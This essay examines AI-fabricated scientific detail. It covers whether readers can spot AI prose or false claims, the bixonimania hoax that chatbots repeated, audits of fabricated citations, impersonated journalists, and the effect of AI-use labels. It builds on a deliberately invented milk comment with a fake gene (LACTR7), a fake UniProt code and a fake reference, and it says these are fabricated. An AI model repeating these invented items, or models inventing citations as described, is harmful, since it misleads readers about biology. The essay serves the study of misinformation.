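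A platform could avoid the problems of detectors by scanning for invalid codes instead of machine-like prose. Such a program would reject Q7LR4X and LACTR7 whether a chatbot wrote the comment or a person paraphrased a chatbot's answer. It wouldn't penalize the biochemist in São Paulo for her English. Most false alarms would be typos, which authors would want to fix, and outdated gene symbols, which the program could recognize from a list of former names.

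## Whether lay readers can tell

Few blogs run a program that looks up gene names, so readers usually have to catch LACTR7 themselves. Recognizing that a model wrote the comment takes different skills from recognizing that its claims are false. A copywriter who uses ChatGPT every day might recognize the style of "Great post! One thing worth adding" without knowing whether the gut has a receptor for casein. A geneticist might know that the gene doesn't exist but assume a confused student wrote the comment.

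### Recognizing a model's prose

Most people are bad at recognizing AI-written text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Of 24 results for text, only two were clearly better than guessing. In one, 576 Hungarian speakers correctly identified the author of a story 66% of the time. In the other, a small study of women chatting online, participants were right 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% if, like readers of a comment thread, they had no such warning.

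The review probably understates somewhat how well people can identify AI-written text. Ramos based each margin of error on the number of raters, and many of the studies had 20 or fewer. Two raters who caught 97% and 99% of AI-written application statements therefore don't count as clearly better than chance. But in some of the largest studies, with more than 500 people each, readers also did no better than guessing.

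Knowing the subject doesn't necessarily help. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were pursuing a doctorate. Thirty-three of them read abstracts of machine-learning papers and guessed whether each was the work of a person, a small open model, or a person whose draft the model had edited. They did no better than chance. Of the 33 abstracts the model had written, they recognized three and attributed 20 entirely to humans. One reader took a model's abstract for the work of "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem".

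*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a similar failure with news, but it deserves less weight. About 98% of the items came from models, which leaves few human texts for comparison. The totals are also inconsistent. The paper reports 2,318 judgments, but 1,054 people judging at least five items each would have made more than 5,000.

People who often use models for writing are much better at spotting AI text than people who rarely or never do. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read short nonfiction articles. Half came from publications such as *Scientific American*, and models wrote the other half to the same titles. The four freelancers who rarely or never used models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, yet their average confidence was 4 out of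 5. Without any training, the five who often used models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. Over 300 articles, the majority vote of those five was wrong once, about as good as the best software detector in the test.

The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and thought people wrote more grammatically than models. The frequent users knew that models overuse words such as "testament" and "crucial" and make fewer grammatical mistakes than people.

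Russell and colleagues tested only five readers and didn't choose them at random. They noticed one outstanding reader in an early test, then looked for others with similar habits. Readers' detection skills, like software, can also become outdated. One of the five caught at least 87% of the AI-written articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, then a new model. An article also gives readers far more text to judge than the milk comment, which has about 75 words.

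Lay readers can learn to recognize AI-written text, at least under laboratory conditions. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they had guessed right became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Those who got no feedback until the end made the most mistakes when they felt surest. Earlier training had raised accuracy only to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), so immediate feedback may explain the difference. Blog readers almost never get such feedback, so they may become more confident in their judgment without becoming more accurate.

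Even a reader who always recognized a model's prose would learn only what an accurate label would have told them.

### Recognizing a false claim

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarizes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 participants read true and false tweets, some written by Twitter users and some by GPT-3, an early model. Participants couldn't tell which tweets GPT-3 had written, but they were good at recognizing false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score for recognizing false tweets was 0.92 when people had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had. The difference was statistically significant but small, and according to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a result about short texts like these doesn't show that AI is more persuasive in general.

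The tweets covered widely discussed topics that many readers already knew something about. Medical advice is harder to judge. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a website where patients write to doctors, and had a model answer them too. Four physicians graded the model's answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. Lay readers who didn't know the source rated these answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' own, and said they would be likely to follow the advice. The model is now old, and a current one would presumably make fewer mistakes, but readers wouldn't be any better at noticing those that remained.

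Chatbot users may think they can spot errors, but they can only describe the ones they noticed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of participants who said they had come across hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign. Readers fooled by an invented gene in a clear, well-organized answer won't mention it in a survey.

### Why technical detail convinces

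Psychologists were studying irrelevant technical detail well before chatbots. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the best-known experiments, by Weisberg and colleagues (2008). Participants read about a psychological finding, then rated a good or bad explanation of it. One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants saw a version that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

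All the groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. But irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students taking a neuroscience course. It didn't have that effect on 48 experts, who liked the good explanations less when they came with irrelevant neuroscience.

The effect has held up, though it is modest and doesn't appear everywhere. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among lay people. In their own study, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation between 2008 and 2022, on a scale from −2 to 2. The brain-scan sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's, from −0.04 to 0.07. In their online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience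 raised ratings, mostly among those with less expertise, but the effect was not detectably larger for bad explanations than for good ones. Experts were not detectably better than others at telling good explanations from bad.

*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports follow-up work which found that neither the length of the explanation nor its jargon accounted for the effect. Väth and colleagues mention a study in which people preferred explanations that referred to something more basic, as psychology can refer to the brain, across examples from several sciences. If this preference accounts for the effect, the milk comment's "casein-sensing receptor in the gut lining" might persuade readers more than the name LACTR7 does, because it seems to explain a familiar experience by a mechanism inside the body.

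Names can still have some effect. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research showing that people prefer explanations that are longer, involve more causes, or attach an empty label to what they explain. These preferences would help a made-up theory of digestion that used a term like "lactose phase-locking", even if the term meant nothing.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested detail that was meaningless as well as irrelevant. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to read the abstracts of two published studies, one on food sharing among foragers and one on former prisoners looking for work, and rate the quality of each study from 0 to 100. He ended one abstract, chosen at random, with an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

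| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant, and 16 people were too few to show much about medicine. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. This is one experiment, and the participants could mostly follow the research they were judging. But the equation resembles a fabricated code in one important way, because readers who couldn't interpret it gave the author credit for it.

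### Judging the writer instead

A reader who can't judge a claim can try to judge the person making it. The psychologist Rainer Bromme and his colleagues describe this as shifting from asking what is true to asking whom to believe. Hardwig thought lay people had to do this, and it is often sensible, but it depends on signs of competence being hard to fake.

Writing used to supply some of these signs. Someone who knew little genetics would probably misuse a term, stay vague, or get the form of a gene name wrong. Few people would have bothered to invent a UniProt code, and most wouldn't have known what one looked like, so an exact code suggested that the writer had at least visited the database. A chatbot can now supply the code, the terminology and the grammar to somebody who has never heard of UniProt. One participant in Akpinar and colleagues' study thought an abstract was less likely to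 be a model's because it contained numbers. The participant was right, but a model can produce numbers as easily as anything else.

Good prose was never a very fair test. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, one doctor's answer about taping an athlete's fingers misspells "circulation" and leaves a letter out of "get". Readers found the model's answers, even the inaccurate ones, easier to understand than the doctors'. Ramos argues that admissions committees should stop treating polished writing as evidence of a candidate's ability, and that AI may help applicants who couldn't afford an editor. The biochemist in São Paulo would benefit in the same way. If her readers had a better way to judge her, they would lose little by ignoring the quality of her English.

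Readers seldom use citations to check what they read. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had about 300 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate how much they trusted each answer. The answers came with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the links came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer. Even these random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one.

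Participants could hover over a citation to see where it led, and did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious. The milk comment's reference to Oyelaran-Marsh et al. would be harder to check, since it has no link. Blog readers may also be less wary than Ding and colleagues' participants, who knew they were dealing with a chatbot.

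### More claims, more persuasion

The largest experiments on AI and persuasion concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with models instructed to change their minds. Supplying facts and evidence worked better than other strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's values. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

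The researchers also found that when one version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on how many claims a model made. This still favors fabrication, because an honest commenter eventually runs out of facts they know about milk, while a model can keep producing claims.

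In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the speaker had "lied or made things up". People were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

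A blog comment would probably have a weaker effect than these conversations. In the 2025 experiments, talking with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from one. Political opinions also differ from beliefs about genes, because people already have views on immigration and some idea of the other side's arguments, but hardly anyone has an opinion about a casein receptor. Readers with no opinion could be easier to persuade, or they may not care enough to remember the claim.

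No study seems to have looked at lay readers who come across fabricated annotations in a comment thread, so all of this evidence is indirect. Researchers could easily test this directly. They could write a true and a false comment about milk, each with and without database codes, and put one of the four under a real blog post. They could ask readers what they believed, whether they had looked anything up, and whether they would repeat the claim to a friend. The results would show whether the codes make false comments more convincing, and whether they also do so for true ones.

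### Checking the milk comment

A reader could check the constructed comment using free public databases. The times below are rough estimates for someone who already knows where to look.

| Detail | Where to look | What the reader finds | Estimated minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACTR7 | HGNC | No human gene with that symbol | 1 |
| Q7LR4X | UniProt | No such entry | 1 |
| rs4988235 | NCBI's database of variants | A real variant, in MCM6 | 2 |
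| What MCM6 does | QuickGO, a search page for Gene Ontology annotations | DNA replication, not sensing milk | 3 |
| Oyelaran-Marsh et al., 2021 | A search for the authors and journal | No such paper or journal | 3 |

QuickGO also accepts function codes, so a reader could enter GO:0000016 and see which proteins have that annotation. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the article's page. The comment doesn't give one, so the reader has to search for the paper by title. When a comment does include a DOI, the reader should check that it leads to a paper with the same title, because an invented reference can include a real paper's DOI.

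The whole check takes about ten minutes for a reader who knows HGNC. A reader who has never heard of it might need half an hour, mostly to find out which databases exist and what their entries mean. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second. If the poster spent 15 seconds asking for the comment and pasting it in, the first reader would spend about 40 times as long checking it, and the second 120 times. Every other reader who wanted to be sure would have to repeat the check, unless the first one to do it posted the results.

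Rejecting the comment can be much quicker, because one failed lookup is enough. Someone who starts with LACTR7 could be done in a minute, but someone who starts with rs4988235, which is real, may never reach a code that fails. A true comment takes longest, because the reader must check the whole list before trusting it. If readers learn to distrust any comment that would take ten minutes to confirm, much of the harm from fabrications may fall on honest commenters who include useful codes.

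A chatbot that searches the databases could probably do the lookups in under a minute. That would make checking practical for people who don't know the databases, but they would be relying on one model to catch another's mistakes and would need to confirm that it had searched.

These lookups mostly catch things that don't exist. Suppose a comment said that LCT shuts down within weeks if people give up milk, and cited PMID:12594539, the paper behind LCT's annotation for lactase activity. The gene is on HGNC's list and the number leads to a real paper about lactase, so the reader would have to read the paper to learn whether it says anything about diet. Errors of this kind may well be more common than made-up names and numbers, as they were when models assigned hospital codes from memory. And if a comment repeats one of UniProt's own mistakes, a reader who checks UniProt will take the mistake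 as confirmation.

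## How invented material spreads

A reader who looks up LACTR7 and finds no such gene avoids being misled, but the comment stays under the blog post, where search engines can index it, chatbots can find it and other readers can copy it. Researchers have rarely traced an invented detail as it spreads this way. The best-documented case is a disease that a Swedish researcher made up.

### Bixonimania

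Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, noticed while teaching students about language models how few knew where the training data comes from. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted a clear case whose path she could trace. Early in 2024, she and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. They described it in two Medium posts in mid-March, then in two preprints that appeared on Preprints.org on 26 April and 6 May. *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* retells much of that report.

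The team left many clues that the papers were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser". The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), states right after its main result that "this entire paper is made up", and in its acknowledgments thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. One of its references leads to the team's own Medium account and is labeled "Fictional Reference". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), claims that the team recruited "fifty made-up individuals" with money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation.

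Other errors take some knowledge to catch. Both preprints put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometers, a range that runs from green to red. The second also reports results for people with skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, a real scale that has only six types, numbered I to VI. A dermatologist would notice the invented types, but to a lay reader these details probably look as technical as the UniProt code in the milk comment.

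Within weeks, chatbots were treating the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine repeats *Nature*'s examples from April 2024: Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers came from questions that named bixonimania, and others from questions about eyelid discoloration caused by blue light. Osmanovic Thunström says that a chatbot given only a description of pink eyelids would first go through conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

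She explains the result mainly by training data. Companies train models on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and she expected the blog posts to end up there. But a company usually takes months to train and release a model, so the answers from April 2024 more likely came from chatbots that searched the web. The first preprint didn't appear until 26 April, so any earlier answers could only have come from the Medium posts. A chatbot that searches can drop a false claim as soon as the pages change, while one learned in training may last until the company replaces the model.

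Searching is also a weak check on invented names. Nobody else had used the word "bixonimania", so a search for it could only return pages that the team had written. Likewise, a chatbot that looked up LACTR7 on the open web instead of in HGNC's list might find the milk comment and nothing to contradict it.

### From a preprint to a journal

In November 2024 the invented disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported on 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles under the eyes, at a hospital in northern India. They found that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the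 second preprint. They didn't diagnose anyone with it. The invented disease fitted their point, which may be why neither they nor the journal's reviewers looked at it closely.

It isn't clear how they found the preprint. A chatbot may have suggested it, but an ordinary search for blue light and eyelids could also have turned it up. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation then made chatbots' answers about the disease more confident, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, but she describes no test that would separate the journal's effect from that of the preprints and blog posts.

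The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. Preprints.org withdrew the preprint by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep on 10 April, three days after *Nature*'s report and nearly two years after posting it. Several chatbots began to give correct answers once the hoax was public.

People invented bixonimania, so the case does not show how often models invent diseases. It also involved only one planted word, tested mostly on chatbots from 2024. But the team made no great effort to promote the word. Osmanovic Thunström had expected that nobody would notice two blog posts and that some filter would keep the preprints out.

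### Counting references to papers that don't exist

A single planted disease can't show how often invented material gets into the scientific literature. Invented references are easier to count because researchers can check whether a cited paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) checked 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in two large databases, used a model to set aside items such as web pages, and searched Google Scholar for whatever was left.

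Even before chatbots became widespread, some references failed this kind of check because of typing errors, odd formatting or obscure journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured that earlier failure rate and counted only the increase since then. This method estimates how many references in a whole collection are fake without deciding whether any particular one is.

| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share of references that were fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
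|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints) | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints) | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (preprints) | Social science, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journals) | Medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, well after people started using ChatGPT to write. Zhao and colleagues suggest that automated research assistants that find and insert citations may explain the delay. They also found more fabricated references in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use.

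Audits like this can greatly overcount fabricated references. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) corrects his earlier finding that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on AI led to no existing work. His software had extracted the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real reference codes look invented. When he used the papers' source files instead and checked the doubtful cases by hand, he found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations he had originally called phantoms was fabricated.

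Zhao and colleagues' method offers some protection against this mistake, because software that misread PDFs in 2021 would have raised the baseline too. Their rate for arXiv is also low, though higher than İlter's. Zhao and colleagues found small numbers of fabrications scattered over many papers, while 11 of İlter's 13 were in two papers. İlter's sample of 50 papers, all on one subject, is too small to settle how fabrications are usually distributed.

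Smaller hand counts show the same trend. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing education research and confirmed that 30 were fabricated. At the field's main US conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In medicine, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), an audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* found that about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

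Nine of İlter's 13 were what he calls chimeras, references that combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One cited a real paper on a method called Self-Refine under its correct arXiv number, but with invented authors and extra words in the title. Anyone who looked up the number would find a real paper on the right subject and might well accept the reference. Automated comparison of author names caught only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

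In 2024 Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for phrases that ChatGPT tended to produce, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They judged that about two-thirds of the papers they found contained undisclosed ChatGPT text. This method can only catch people who didn't reread their own text, so it gives little indication of how many others used ChatGPT without disclosing it.

### What the checks let through

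Submissions that arXiv moderators reject contain far more fabricated references than those they accept, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent citations submitted still pass moderation. Journals seem to catch an even smaller share. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing untraceable references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained.

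Papers with fabricated references are rarely corrected. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified. If editors and reviewers miss this many fabricated references, a comment thread without either is unlikely to catch more.

Published references then spread through search tools. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work that other papers cite, even if it has no copy of it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for papers that don't seem to exist. A researcher who looked up one of these titles would find it listed, apparently with citations.

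The audit accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. A fabricated reference that several authors had copied could therefore pass as genuine, so the audit's count could leave out the fabrications that had spread furthest.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, is most concerned about review articles, which summarize a field. If a review relies on one unreliable paper, later authors may repeat its conclusion until it looks like the consensus. Science bloggers often start from reviews because these are easier to read than the original studies, so an error in a review could easily reach the public.

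### Real people's names

Fabricated references can also damage or flatter real people. When Zhao and colleagues could match the names on a nonexistent paper to real researchers, those researchers had published 68.8% more papers than researchers named in comparable genuine references. Well-known names appear more often in training data and make a false reference more convincing.

In May 2026 a reader sent the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne a paper bearing Coyne's name and photograph and asked whether he had written it. On his blog, Why Evolution Is True, Coyne called it "a complete fabrication" and partly gibberish. He had used Google and the chatbot Grok to look for the journal named on the paper, the *Journal of Evolutionary Genetics and Adaptation*, and found no such journal.

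Coyne's commenters blamed AI. One ran the image through Claude, which listed six suspicious features, including three different spellings of the species' name. Another searched for the species, "Aldaes algahil", and got results about a song and fruity vodka. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence that AI made something, but anyone can check the spellings. Nobody in the discussion knew who had made the paper or where the reader had found it. One commenter feared that the paper would appear in searches for Coyne's name, but there is no sign that it did.

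In a story that a blog reposted as *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026), NBC News described a network of fake journals that had published more than a hundred AI-generated papers, some under the names of real professors. One fake paper listed Vasant Dhar of New York University as its author and appeared on his Google Scholar profile. He learned of it when a colleague asked him about it.

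Some false attributions barely spread. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the pink slime researchers become the pink slime* describes invented quotations attributed to researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They appeared on obscure websites and on a Bangladeshi English-language school's Facebook page, which had 740 followers. The researchers had no reason to think that many people saw the quotations, but worried about what would happen if one went viral.

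### "Fake Caroline"

In September 2026, the British science journalist Caroline Williams revealed that an impostor using her name had pitched stories to editors at *Nature* and *Science*. Cutts (2026) reports in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked* that the pitches fitted Williams's usual subjects. *Science* bought one, published it in its news section and paid the impostor.

Many science journalists immediately suspected AI, though Cutts treats this as a suspicion. The proven deception was about who wrote the story, and a story under a false name can still be accurate. But the impostor had the benefit of both Williams's reputation and the magazine's, and either would make a false claim about lactase more believable than an unfamiliar pseudonym would.

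In Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026), Tom Zeller Jr., the founding editor of the science magazine *Undark*, uses the case to discuss the influx of AI-written pitches to editors, including those at science publications like his. An editor at the Toronto magazine *The Local* had a similar experience with a writer who called herself Victoria. The editor had decided to assign her story before looking closely at her work. Her bylines were mostly in New York magazines and British newspapers, which was odd for someone supposedly in Toronto, and she had apparently done many interviews without any promise of payment.

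Cutts expects honest newcomers to suffer most. An editor who has been fooled may prefer writers they already know, which would make it harder for new writers to enter science journalism. Schneier and Sanders proposed much the same defense for outlets that want only human writing, and it would put newcomers at the same disadvantage.

### How much AI-written text is there?

Some people post invented science sincerely. Amateurs who have developed a theory with a chatbot, sometimes including new terminology, often want experts to read it. In 2025 a LessWrong moderator estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were arriving on the site, each claiming to have discovered an emergent process while talking to a model. LessWrong screens new users, which can stop these posts before readers see them. Physics forums and blogs attracted homemade theories of everything long before chatbots, but their moderators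 seldom publish counts, so it is hard to say how much the number of such posts has grown.

The audit of references gives an indirect view. Among papers with fabricated references, 32.1% of those on arXiv and 51% of those on SSRN had a senior author with no earlier publications on record. Some of these authors will be young academics rather than amateurs. As a group, people who cite nonexistent papers used to publish much less than their peers, but by 2025 they had largely caught up. Zhao and colleagues think models have made it easier for inexperienced or sloppy authors to produce many papers.

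Estimates for the web as a whole are much higher and rougher. In October 2024 *Wired* reported that the detection company Pangram had scanned more than 270,000 recent Medium posts and classed about 47% as likely AI-generated. Another detection company, Originality.ai, flagged about 40% of a smaller sample of Medium posts from 2024 and 3.4% of posts from 2018. Hardly anyone used language models to blog in 2018, so most of that 3.4% was probably false positives, which suggests that most of the rise is real. Medium's chief executive replied that filtering and human curation kept such posts away from most readers.

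In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and found that about half of the newest ones were mainly AI-written. By contrast, the 2025 study of American newspapers that compared Pangram with GPTZero found that about 9% of articles were partly or fully AI-written. Newspapers have editors and much of the web is marketing, which may partly explain the difference.

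Detection companies also have an incentive to report high numbers, and none of these samples isolates science commentary. A high share of AI-written posts doesn't mean a high share of fabrications, since many of the posts may be accurate or too vague to be wrong. It also doesn't mean that people read them. Graphite found that about 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search were human-written, so much AI-written text may be on pages that almost nobody visits. Invented names are an exception because the only page that mentions LACTR7 has no competition in searches for that name, while an AI-written article about milk competes with thousands of better ones.

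### The loop

These findings suggest a loop in which someone posts an invented detail, a search engine indexes it, a chatbot repeats it, and someone else posts the chatbot's answer. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From a post or paper to a search index | Google Scholar lists works that don't seem to exist | Documented for scholarly references |
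| From a web page to a chatbot's answer | Chatbots described bixonimania soon after the Medium posts | Documented in one deliberate test |
| From a preprint to a journal | *Cureus* published the bixonimania citation; most untraceable references in bioRxiv preprints survived into print | Documented |
| From a chatbot's answer to a new text | Fabricated references rose with AI use | Strongly suggested for papers, inferred for blogs and forums |
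| From a new text to a more confident chatbot | Osmanovic Thunström's view of the *Cureus* citation | Inferred |
| From published text to the next generation of models | Zhao and colleagues point out that companies train models on the papers they audited | Inferred |

Nobody seems to have traced a single fabrication from a model to an online post, back into a chatbot's answer, and then into a later writer's work. To do so, a researcher would need to know that a model had invented the detail, find the first post containing it, and show that the later writer got it from a chatbot rather than from the post. Chat logs could provide this evidence, but they are private.

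Suppose a student reads the milk comment and asks a chatbot what LACTR7 does. A good model working from memory would probably reject the name, but one that searched the web might find the comment and summarize it. If the student then repeats that summary in a blog post on milk, the next person who searches finds two pages that agree and seem independent, though both depend on the same invented sentence.

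Labels may be lost as a claim spreads. A chatbot may leave out the label beside a comment when it summarizes the page, and a watermark is lost once somebody rewords the claim. Bixonimania is a discouraging precedent. The first preprint stated outright that it was made up, which is a plainer warning than any platform's label, but the name of the disease spread without the warning.

A check against HGNC's list works equally well at every stage, as long as the gene's name travels with the claim.

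Deleting the comment would keep new readers from finding it there, but would not remove copies elsewhere. A blogger who spots the error early could instead leave the comment up and reply that no such gene exists. Anyone who searched for LACTR7 would then find the correction on the same page. A chatbot that overlooked the Starfleet Academy might miss it too.

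## What a label does to trust and belief

Chatbots repeated the bixonimania preprint despite its statement that the whole paper was made up. People are more likely than chatbots to notice a warning, so supporters of labels expect them to protect readers, while critics expect them to punish honest writers. Both could be right, because a label on the milk comment could change what readers think of the commenter, whether they believe in LACTR7, whether they look it up, and how much they trust the unlabeled comment underneath. Researchers have tested all four effects, but mostly with news, letters and social media posts. No study seems to have tested labels on comments under a science blog.

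### Trust in the author

The best-documented effect is that people trust authors less when they disclose that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* reports 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, which had more than 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants judged professors, supervisors, analysts, artists and investment funds, and consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. The penalty remained when the researchers varied the wording of the disclosure, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller, but still there, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann explain that using AI makes people's work seem less legitimate, meaning less like the accepted way of doing it.

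Authors lost even more trust when somebody else exposed their AI use. Suppose, as an invented example, that exposure reduces trust one and a half times as much as disclosure does. A writer who cared only about trust would then do better to keep quiet as long as the chance of getting caught was below two in three. Someone who comments once under a pseudonym has little trust to lose either way.

A label that a platform applies without asking the author is closer to exposure than to disclosure, so it may well reduce readers' trust in the author more than the author's own note would. If the detector is wrong, someone who wrote every word suffers that greater loss of trust.

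Readers don't seem to penalize AI use that they can't see. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that unlabeled AI alterations to posts had no significant effect on trust. A post could even seem more credible when the model added new content instead of only changing the style, although nobody had verified the additions. The receptor and citation in the milk comment are additions of this kind.

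*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) examines how readers' opinions of an author change when they learn about AI use after reading. In the study, 261 people in Japan read texts by fictitious authors and rated each author's trustworthiness, competence, warmth and likability. They were then told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, and rated the author again. GPT-4o had written all the texts, with light human correction, so only the disclosure varied.

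Ratings fell further as the percentage rose. Trustworthiness, warmth and likability fell most for letters to friends, such as thank-you letters, which are supposed to come from the person who signs them. Informative and analytical texts, such as an encyclopedia entry about an animal or an essay disputing a scientific theory, were closer to science commentary. Readers of these texts more often questioned whether the author knew the subject. Such texts made up a third of the total but drew 76 of the 144 explanations that mentioned lost credibility or expertise. One participant said it was unclear whether the author had verified the specialized information that AI supplied, a reasonable concern when the subject is a gene such as LACTR7.

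In 183 of 929 explanations, participants described the AI use as appropriate help, usually when the disclosed AI share was below half. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use. Some participants also thought better of an author after learning that AI had written none of the text.

The design probably overstates the effect of an ordinary label. Participants had already formed an impression of a human author before the revelation, unlike readers who see a label above a post. Answering the same questions again right afterward may also have encouraged participants to change their answers.

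The study closest to science commentary, by Akpinar and colleagues, found no such penalty. The researchers told one group of participants who or what had written each abstract; a different group couldn't recognize the AI-written ones. The figures below are average trust ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.38 | 0.78 |
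| Written by a person, edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness itself raises trust, even in abstracts that a model wrote. Their figures suggest this for the first two kinds of abstract, but the rating for the third barely changed. Still, knowing that a model had written an abstract didn't reduce trust in it. When readers who knew the sources compared all three versions of an abstract, they chose the edited one 55% of the time. This is encouraging for the biochemist in São Paulo, who supplies the science and lets a model improve her English.

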